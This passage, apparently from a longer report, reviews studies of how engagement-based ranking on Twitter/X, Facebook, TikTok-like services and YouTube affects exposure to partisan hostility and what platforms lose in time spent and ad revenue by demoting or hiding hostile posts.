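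### Ukraine, and users who mention each other

Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, repeated the analysis on pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources in Ukraine. In the seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each word referring to the other nation was associated with 4% to 23% more engagement. Out-group words were the strongest predictor of engagement for both groups of sources on Facebook and for pro-Ukrainian sources on Twitter. The pattern extends beyond American parties, although it was weaker than among American news outlets.

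The link became weaker still after the invasion. On pro-Ukrainian pages, the increase in engagement per out-group word fell from 16% to 7% on Facebook and from 23% to 6% on Twitter. Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained one classifier to recognise hostility toward Russia and another to recognise solidarity with Ukraine, which the American study had not done. Solidarity was associated with more engagement than hostility was. The same was true of 149,000 tweets posted in Ukraine by ordinary users rather than news outlets.

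By then only about 2% of Ukrainians had a positive view of Russia, yet contempt for Russia did not attract the most attention. Perhaps hostility had become so common that it no longer stood out, or perhaps frightened people wanted encouragement more than they wanted more insults to Russia. We can't tell which from the data, but they do show that the advantage of hostile posts depends on circumstances, so a company can't treat it as a fixed fact about its users.

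*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) seems to contradict the American result. Across nine countries, tweets that mentioned a user from the other political side got less engagement than tweets that mentioned one from the author's own side, although the difference was not statistically significant in Canada. More toxic interactions also got less engagement than less toxic ones.

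The two results concern different situations. A senator who mocks the other party is posting to followers who mostly agree, while someone who tags an opponent in a quarrel is addressing that opponent, and onlookers may have little reason to join in. Hostility seems to earn the most engagement when the audience is on the poster's own side, which would also explain why the American effect was so much larger for politicians than for news outlets. If so, results from politicians' accounts are a poor guide to the average user's posts.

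### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking adds to the hostility people see by comparing two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, covering the page meanwhile so that participants couldn't read the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked the participant about every tweet.

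Participants judged which way each political tweet leaned and whether its author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility toward a person or group on the other side. This measure is somewhat broader than out-group hostility, since it includes frustration with one senator over one vote. The ranked tweets contained 0.24 standard deviations more of this animosity than the newest ones. The language model GPT-4 judged the same tweets and gave broadly similar results, so the difference doesn't come only from participants being quick to see hostility.

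In an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), participants saw out-group animosity in 8.5% of the newest-first tweets. An increase of 0.24 standard deviations works out at roughly three more such tweets in every hundred, a rise of about a third from a low starting point. Someone who reads 30 tweets in a sitting would see about one more.

Anger rose more than animosity did, with ranked political tweets expressing 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Participants said whether each political tweet made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. The ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own by 0.08.

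This is strong evidence that Twitter's ranking at the time showed users more hostility than their choice of accounts alone would have. The study compared two feeds for the same person on the same day, so differences between people cannot explain the result. However, the participants were not typical of Twitter users, as they were younger than most and 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Milli and colleagues report that the effects on animosity and on feelings toward the other side held separately for left-leaning and right-leaning users.

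### What the same readers said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, because a defender of the ranking could argue that it served people's tastes better than the accounts they followed did. For example, someone may follow a columnist for the angry columns and put up with the recipes.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Ranking also added the most anger among political tweets. This counts against the view that users simply want the extra hostility, at least if their answers are a fair guide to what they want.

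The researchers then built a third feed, the stated-preference timeline, from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The timeline contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking and contained less animosity.

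But almost all of the reduction in animosity came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Participants objected to those attacks but hardly at all to attacks on the other side, which remained about as common as before. The feed also became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other side, so the political tweets that remained were more agreeable to readers. Participants' feelings toward the two sides did not differ significantly from those they reported with Twitter's own ranking.

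This weakens the case that asking users will be enough to remove out-group hostility. It also suggests why engagement ranking may show people insults they don't want. People may well reply to an insult to their own party, and the code that Twitter published a few weeks after the audit weighted replies far above likes, so the ranking would show them more such insults. Milli and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the ranking may add less hostility today, because X has since cut the weight of a reply.

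The researchers removed much of the side effect with a small change to how they broke ties. When two tweets had the same score, they put the one without out-group animosity first instead of choosing at random. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, so the change greatly reduced hostile tweets, and it did so without giving readers more from their own side. Both versions had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. A company that could choose from more than a thousand might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

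### Facebook and Instagram without their ranking

A much larger experiment than the audit, which recorded reactions to single tweets, tested the effects of using a different feed for months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on this experiment, a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers gave some of them a newest-first feed and left the others on the ranked one.

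People with the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on both services and were less active there. Part of that time went to competitors, with use rising 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube (Prithvi Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). A company that simply switched off its ranking would therefore lose ad impressions, some of them to rivals.

The drop in time spent does not show that hostility had been keeping people there, because removing the ranking also removes the other things it does well, such as finding a cousin's wedding photos from yesterday among two hundred newer posts. An experiment that measures the effect of hostility has to remove hostile posts and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

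On Facebook, according to Prithvi Iyer, the newest-first feed cut the share of uncivil content people saw by almost half. Facebook's ranking was therefore showing them nearly twice as large a share as the newest-first feed did, which agrees with the Twitter audit. Incivility is closer to toxicity than to out-group hostility, though, and a politely worded sneer would not count. But the newest-first feed also contained more political content, and its share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher.

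Facebook's ranking thus seems to have favoured rude posts while holding back unreliable sources. A quality score can lower the rank of an unreliable publisher's posts while the engagement terms raise a respectable newspaper's post that starts a furious argument.

Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on how people felt about the parties (affective polarization), on disagreement over issues or on political knowledge during the three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment in which researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users. Those users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not measurably change either.

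The ranked feed in the 2020 experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to reduce the reach of unreliable news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

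Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, or 59 units for every 100. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall and were in force throughout, the usual ranking would have produced about 78 units. By this rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, rather than 41% less. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods do not match exactly.

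Nobody has made the same estimate for uncivil content. If the emergency changes also held back some uncivil posts, Facebook's ordinary ranking added more incivility than the experiment suggests.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Everyone in the 2020 experiment had already been using a ranked feed, and removing the ranking may not reverse its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could study both removing and adding ranking because X let users choose between a ranked tab and a newest-first tab. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before that, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first one.

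Among people used to the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on newest-first. Switching from the ranked feed to newest-first lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant.

Switching the ranking on also moved people's opinions to the right. People gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all such questions. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Neither change altered affective polarization, and Gauthier and colleagues describe the estimates as precise.

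The researchers attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Participants who tried the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds whichever tab they used. Their newest-first feeds therefore contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Another possibility is that people who had deliberately chosen the newest-first tab differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

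The experiment measured who wrote the posts in each feed but not how hostile they were, so its evidence on hostility is indirect. Political activists wrote 22% of posts in the newest-first feed and 27% in the ranked feed, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Activists' posts are more likely than news organisations' to attack the other side, but many are appeals for volunteers. The share from entertainment accounts rose more than activists' share, from 42% to 52%, so the extra use of X may have had little to do with politics.

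### Why the results differ

The Twitter audit and the Facebook experiment have compatible results, although people often cite the first as proof that algorithms polarize and the second as proof that they do not. Both found more hostile or uncivil material in the ranked feed. Their findings on readers' feelings differ because the audit measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, while the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X measured how people felt about the parties in general. A person can be annoyed by ten tweets in a morning and still rate the other party 25 out of 100 in both July and September.

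The Meta experiment was also too short to detect a slow effect on polarization, though its null result excludes a fast one. American affective polarization rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the forty years to 2020, or less than 0.03 a year. If ranked feeds caused all of that increase, and removing them reversed it at the same speed, the effect over three months would be about 0.007 standard deviations, well below the roughly 0.03 that the experiment could reliably detect. This calculation isn't evidence that feeds caused the increase, much of which came before social media existed.

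The newest-first feed is also not a fully neutral baseline. Ranking had already influenced whom people followed, as the experiment on X shows, so a newest-first feed contains some of ranking's past effects. Publishers also kept writing for the feeds that had not changed. The comparisons therefore probably understate how much hostility ranking adds. But a newest-first feed also favours whoever posts most often, such as news organisations, so part of any difference between the feeds comes from the habits of frequent posters. On Facebook, the newest-first feed contained more politics than the ranked one.

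Finally, companies add different filters to their engagement predictions and change them without notice. In late 2020 Facebook was making an unusual effort to hold back unreliable news, and in February 2023 Twitter had a new owner. A finding about one of these rankings may not hold for the other, or for the same service three years later. We can infer little about TikTok from either, because people there mostly watch what is recommended and have less of a feed they chose themselves to compare it with.

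The evidence on what feeds contain supports the critics of ranking. Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more attacks than the accounts they followed would have, and Facebook's showed them more incivility. But the best available estimate of the increase on Twitter is modest, and most of the hostility was there without ranking, so users and networks may well be the larger cause.

### A test that would settle it

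A decisive experiment would have to give every group the same pool of posts and change only the order. One group would see the posts ranked by predicted engagement, another in random order, and a third ranked by what users say they want. The participants should be new to the service, so that no earlier ranking has influenced whom they follow. A classifier built to recognise out-group hostility, as opposed to rudeness, would count the attacks each group saw.

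The company could also use the random-order group to find out whether hostility earns more engagement. It would know how many people had seen each post, and ranking would not have selected those people, so it could compare shares per thousand views for attacks and for other posts. This would separate readers' tastes from the effect of ranking, which the share counts from Congress and the news outlets cannot do.

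If the engagement-ranked group saw clearly more attacks than the random-order group, ranking would be adding to hostility. If the group whose feed was ranked by stated preferences saw as many as the engagement-ranked group, the case that people want attacks would be much stronger.

Even this would miss ranking's effect on what people write. To measure that, a company would have to change the ranking for everyone in a city, a region or a language for at least a year, so that publishers there could no longer gain from tailoring posts to the old one. If attacks became rarer there but not elsewhere, the existing experiments would have missed a large part of ranking's effect. If publishers kept posting as many attacks as before, the critics would have to give up the claim that ranking creates the supply of attacks.

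## What a platform loses when it shows less hostility

Switching to a newest-first feed removes all of the ranking, so the drop in use that follows doesn't show what a platform would lose by only reducing hostility. In four field experiments, researchers hid toxic posts, moved partisan attacks down the page, promoted or added friendlier material, and in one case replaced the whole feed with random posts. The losses varied widely.

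### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited their 742 participants in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at Americans on desktop computers. For two weeks their browser extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 participants. The cut-off was a toxicity score of 0.3, equivalent to three in ten human raters calling a text toxic. Hidden posts usually vanished in under half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

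The extension filtered out more than swearing. It would have hidden "Women are not as smart as men", which scores 0.63 for toxicity, but it could still have missed a politely worded sneer at a party's voters. It hid 6.6% of what the three platforms offered these users, which cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The mix of topics hardly changed, so users were not simply reacting to a loss of political news.

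| Change per user | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) |
| Posts and comments offered | −23% | No change |
| Ads per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts | −30% | −25% |

The ad figures include the few ads that the extension hid, so hiding them did not cause the fall. The evidence for the Twitter figure is weak, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

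On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell about three times as much as the time they spent. Facebook puts ads between posts, and people went through far fewer posts in a slightly shorter visit. Measuring only time spent would have missed most of the commercial loss. It is unclear why people scrolled more slowly, but they may have read the remaining posts more carefully.

The platforms lose little money per user. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand impressions, showing 2.3 fewer ads a day costs Facebook about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year. Twitter, at $1.74 per thousand, loses about 36 cents per user per year. Both figures cover desktop use only.

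Much of the lost time went to competitors. Treated users spent roughly 2.3 fewer minutes per day on the three filtered platforms combined, and 1.8 more minutes on 38 other networking sites, a rise of 22%. The increase was on social media such as Reddit, not on messaging apps. There was no sign that people had moved to their phones instead, at least on Twitter, where they also posted less from the mobile app.

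Users who read fewer insults also wrote less toxic posts, even though the extension did not alter what they wrote. This suggests that people pick up rudeness from what they read.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The participants were heavy desktop users, and Democrats were over-represented. Likes, posts and reposts did not clearly change. When the calculation allows for correlation between the same person's results on different days, the effect on the overall engagement index is significant only at the 10% level across the three platforms, though the evidence is stronger for Facebook. The people who had seen the most toxic content beforehand reacted most strongly, so a service whose users see less of it might lose less engagement. In a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

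### The break-even price

If ad impressions fall by a share d, the price of each must rise by a share r to keep revenue level:

(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1, so r = d / (1 − d)

For Facebook, d is 0.27, so r is 0.27 / 0.73, or about 37%, and the price per thousand would have to rise from $6.72 to about $9.20. For Twitter, d is 0.06 and r is about 6%, so the price would have to rise from $1.74 to about $1.85.

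These central estimates are imprecise. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true fall on Facebook could be anywhere from 17% to 36.5%, which would require a price rise of about 20% to 57%. On Twitter, the required rise ranges from zero to about 14%. These figures don't show whether advertisers would pay more for a calmer feed.

A company could also make up the shortfall by showing ads more often. To show as many ads as before to people who scroll through 23% fewer items, Facebook would have to go from one ad for every eight posts and comments to roughly one for every six and a half. Some users would find that annoying enough to leave.

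The estimate covers one fairly aggressive policy. A cut-off above 0.3 would hide less and presumably cost less, although Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that their choice of cut-off mattered less than they had expected.

### Replacing the feed with random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest of the four experiments, run in India with a TikTok-like video service that has about 200 million users and is given the pseudonym TipTop. The company gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts and kept another 6 million on the normal ranking for comparison.

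Kalra counted a post as toxic if Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, rated it abusive and TipTop's own system classed it as political. Kalra wanted to find verbal attacks and threats against India's Muslim minority. The combined measure is closer to out-group hostility than a toxicity score alone.

Over a month, TipTop users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the service. Some or all of the lost time may be unrelated to the drop in toxic posts, because someone who came for cricket and film songs would have had reason to leave a random feed even if the service had never carried a hateful post.

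A user with the normal feed saw 247 posts in the month, 19 of them toxic. A user with a random feed saw 212, about 14 of them toxic. The toxic share fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%, so roughly half of the drop in toxic views came from people looking at fewer posts. Most of the hostility remained when the posts were random, which supports the view that users and creators are to blame. But the creators were still making videos for the old ranking, since 99% of the audience still had it.

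The averages also hide two opposite effects:

- The users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment saw 49% less of it with a random feed. Comparable users with the normal feed saw 38 such posts in the month.
- The users who had seen the least saw more of it, about 13 toxic posts instead of 10.

So personalisation had been showing hostile content to people who liked it and shielding some of those who didn't. A rule that simply banned personalised feeds would remove that protection.

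People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw. Their chance of sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. Kalra concludes that users seek out posts that suit their tastes when the feed stops supplying them. That fits the demand-side view, but the sharing rate could also have risen because people like to share a certain amount of toxic material and became less choosy when they saw less of it. In a model fitted to the data, a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by 0.16%.

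In a follow-up survey of over 8,000 users, those who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. Political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points or more.

Kalra also calculates that the company lost one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 fewer toxic posts a user saw. Each user saw about five fewer toxic posts, so the loss was about two rupees per user per month. The rise in ad prices needed to recover it depends on how the service places its ads. Prices would have to rise by 54% if ad impressions fell in proportion to time spent, but by only 16% if they fell in proportion to posts viewed, which dropped by 14%.

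The experiment has the advantage over the browser studies that it did not rely on volunteers, since users had consented through the terms of service, and that it took place outside an election period. But it is a poor guide to what a careful company would lose. Kalra's own simulations suggest that mixing random and personalised posts would reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

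### Pushing partisan attacks down the page

A company can also move hostile posts lower in the feed instead of removing them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), differs from it on the point that matters most to a company.

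A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had introduced this way of turning survey measures into a ranking objective. This method captures contempt for an out-group much more closely than a toxicity score does, but a post that only sneered at the other side might express just one or two of the eight attitudes and so not count as hostile.

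About a tenth of the posts participants saw before the experiment counted as hostile. The researchers left the feeds alone for three days, then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down for half of the group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it instead added about 11 hostile posts a day, chosen to agree with the reader's politics.

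People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to three years or more of rising American polarization. But the margins of error are wide (from 0.2 to 4.1 points for the first result), and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the day after the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

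The 2024 version reports no significant difference in visits, time, posting, likes or reposts, but accounts of the published version do report differences. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Neither article gives a figure. In the 2024 version, the treated group liked a slightly smaller share of posts than the control group (4.2% against 5.0%), so whether the engagement rate rises or falls seems to depend on the analysis. Demotion probably reduced use of X, but it is unclear by how much.

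Piccardi and colleagues paid participants $20 and told them to use X every day, which is sensible in a study of attitudes. As a result, the experiment could detect shorter visits but not any larger loss from people gradually leaving X.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is only weak evidence against the belief that contempt is especially engaging, because X had already chosen all these posts partly for their predicted engagement.

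### Promoting and adding friendlier posts

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran longer than the other three experiments and tested more than one idea. Its organisers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might benefit society, and a panel of academics judged the entries. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report on three winning designs and two that the team built from Jigsaw's classifiers.

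| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy the usual image of each party | Not significant |
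| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news on the user's own topics from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of all but a control group of 2,729 between September 2024 and February 2025.

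Taken together, the five rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it grows in the United States in an average two and a half years. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement. The rankers had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, but general trust in people rose a little.

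The 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds might easily have missed an effect this small, so its null result doesn't contradict this one.

Stray and colleagues subtitled their paper "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", but engagement fell on two of the three platforms. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes per day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, and 0.32 more on X. The X result supports the weaker claim in the paper's text, that bridging content need not conflict with a business built on engagement, but it doesn't support the subtitle as a description of all three platforms.

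The minutes lost on Facebook and gained on X (formerly Twitter) don't cancel out, because they belong to different companies and sell for different prices. If ads appear at the rates the hiding experiment recorded, about 0.6 per minute on Facebook and 0.4 on X, and sell at 2022 prices, Facebook would lose about 54 cents per user per year and X would gain about 8 cents. These are rough figures for desktop use, and the hiding experiment showed that the number of ads users see may not track the minutes they spend. But the figures suggest that X's gain would not persuade Meta to show less hostility.

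The result for X still matters for the argument about the frontier. If X's ranking had already held attention as well as possible, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to lengthen people's visits while reducing polarization. Four of the five rankers seemed to do so, and only Diverse Approval reduced time there. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge say they do not know why X differed from the other two platforms.

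However, people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations averaged over all the rankers and platforms. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both showed people posts from strangers, and Challenging Stereotypes did so in place of political posts they might have valued. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones is the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarization without a significant effect on reported experience.

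An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller service, had a more encouraging result. A feed that limited the most extreme posts showed people less toxicity and outrage than an engagement-based feed (Northwestern University, 2026). Its users reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election, and how much people posted, liked and shared did not differ significantly between the feeds. Together with the challenge's results, this suggests that users mind unwanted additions to their feeds more than the loss of hostile posts, though Bluesky's users may have been less interested in hostile posts to begin with.

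The main weakness of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is attrition. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 completed the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankers, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the people who remained may be unusually patient. The team has also yet to publish how much toxic content each group saw. Until it does, nobody can say how many minutes of use were lost for a given reduction in hostility.

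### Why the method changes the price

| Method | Hostile content seen | Use of the service | Political feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, six weeks | Average toxicity down 73% | Facebook: time −9%, ads −27%; Twitter: ads −6% | Not reported |
| Random posts, one month | Toxic posts down 27% | Time −35%, posts viewed −14% | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Demoting, one week | Hostile posts down 91% | Some loss on X, size unknown | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer |
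| Promoting or adding, up to six months | Not yet reported | Facebook −0.37 and Reddit −0.20 minutes a day, X +0.32 | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

Hiding toxic content removed far more hostility than random selection did, and reduced the time users spent by far less. The two studies define toxicity differently and cover different countries, so the exact ratio between their results means little, but the gap is much too wide for definitions to explain. Most of TipTop's loss came from removing personalisation, so the 35% doesn't measure what a platform would lose by reducing hate.

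Hiding a toxic post also hides the discussion around it. On Facebook and Twitter, the extension removed a toxic post and its visible replies, and on Twitter it also removed the rest of a thread after a toxic reply. Some of those replies were presumably civil, and some readers would have spent several minutes on them. Demotion keeps the thread available to anyone willing to scroll, so the platform should lose less per hostile post, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same users for long enough to know.

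Each news story a platform adds to the feed displaces something the ranking had chosen, and the platform may have to find or license the stories. However, adding stories can reach people who rarely see hostile posts, for whom hiding those posts does nothing.

### What a browser extension cannot measure

Three of the four studies used a browser extension. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that this method of reranking feeds overcame a seemingly insurmountable challenge, because researchers no longer need a platform's approval. But an extension works only on a computer, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The participants in the hiding experiment did over half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on a desktop, yet they still saw toxic posts on their phones. Across all devices, the extension hid about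 4.4% of what they would have seen on Twitter, compared with 7.2% on the desktop. A company that hid the same posts everywhere would probably reduce hostility more than the extension did, but its usage might also fall further.

During the hiding experiment, the platforms kept offering treated users as much toxic content as before, because their ranking models received no signal that the extension was removing it. A company that changed its own ranking could train the model on how people behaved afterwards and learn what else keeps them interested. The experiments may therefore overstate the loss.

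These experiments also don't measure changes in what publishers post, a gap that Milli and colleagues note in the 2020 Facebook experiment too. If a platform demoted attacks for everyone, a publisher that relies on them to draw readers would lose readers immediately. It might switch to milder posts that hold readers nearly as well, and the platform would recover part of its loss. Or it might take its followers to a rival platform.

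Ordinary users would change too. In the hiding experiment, users who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were 25% to 30% less toxic. If a platform filtered everyone's feed, there would be less to filter, and people who come for the fights would find fewer of them, even in the comments. Stray and colleagues expect such knock-on effects to make a real launch reduce polarization by more than their experiment did. That seems likely, but the same effects could also raise or lower usage.

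Some of the challenge's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let Bluesky's users choose feeds of this kind. It should show whether people stay with a friendlier feed without being paid, but the people who choose one will be those who already dislike hostility.

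## Results inside companies that changed their ranking objective

Unlike researchers who rely on browser extensions, companies can change a feed on phones as well as computers, for millions of people at once, and measure the effects for years. Some of their results have become public through company blogs, papers by employees and leaked documents.

### What engagement ranking earns

Users in Twitter's newest-first holdout saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of ads fell in proportion, Twitter would have had to charge about 61% more per ad to earn as much from these users.

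Some of that difference comes from the ranked feed having more tweets to show, rather than from putting them in a better order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the company's own paper on the experiment, explains that the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets that a followed account had liked. Someone who follows 40 quiet accounts can run out of new tweets in a newest-first feed but not in the ranked one.

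Twitter's ranking also had quality filters, and the newest-first group saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher than the group with the ranked feed. The 2023 audit of Twitter nevertheless found more out-group animosity in the ranked feed. Both findings can be true, because an abuse filter can miss a politely worded attack.

Other companies told Cunningham and colleagues that test users given newest-first feeds spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and that these declines lasted for months or years. In the 2020 election experiment, such feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. One likely reason is that people follow far more accounts than they want to see posts from. According to PPC Land, a YouTube director said in 2026 that subscribers skip 90% of the uploads in their feed.

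In Facebook's 2018 test of a mostly newest-first feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a Facebook test, possibly the same one, in which people without ranking hid 50% more posts but scrolled for longer to find something interesting. They saw more ads as a result, so revenue rose. A worse feed can therefore earn more for a while, and a company that looked at only a few days of revenue would have misjudged the change.

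Facebook's staff rarely questioned the value of ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, who published leaked documents at Gizmodo, quote a May 2018 presentation in which an employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably", adding that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous". In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), squidgetx, a former employee of an unnamed social media company, recalls an internal report that claimed to prove the value of ranking by switching it off for a few users for a few weeks. Such a test can't show what a whole service without ranking would be like, because those users' friends and favourite publishers were still posting for a ranked feed.

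The holdout experiments show that a company would lose a great deal by simply returning to a newest-first feed. But the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used quality scores and many other adjustments, so the results don't establish that engagement is the best objective.

### YouTube, from clicks to watch time

YouTube once relied heavily on clicks to rank videos. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the company gives the example of a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms. Each click looked like a success, even though the viewer hadn't found the highlights. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%.

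Cunningham and colleagues say that retention rose in the long term, but YouTube's post gives no figure. Watch time is also a form of engagement, so YouTube replaced one measure of attention with a better one. It told video makers at the time that it was optimising for longer viewing sessions, which suit a company that sells advertising.

YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five stars, and trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers it didn't ask. The company looked beyond watch time partly because of advertisers. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube's planned measure of "quality watch time" was meant to favour videos more palatable to advertisers and the public, though the company had not settled how it would work.

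The best evidence that ranking for quality can be profitable comes from a narrower change. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%. Within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that kept the old ranking. YouTube puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

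YouTube went further in 2019 and demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, this cut the time non-subscribers spent watching such videos through recommendations by 70%. YouTube doesn't say how total watch time changed, which is needed to judge the cost. It does say that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so it loses a chance to sell an ad whenever someone watches one.

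YouTube also disputes that borderline content is unusually engaging, as Mark Zuckerberg had said it was on Facebook. For example, YouTube says that videos claiming the earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. This is weak evidence, because views depend partly on how often YouTube recommends a video. The company's surveys are more persuasive, since they found that only a very small portion of viewers were satisfied with borderline videos. But a small, devoted audience can supply a lot of watch time.

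### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook began showing fewer viral videos. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America*, people spent about 50 million fewer hours a day on the service as a result. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The number of daily users in the United States and Canada fell by 700,000 that quarter, but without a control group nobody can say how much of that drop was due to the change.

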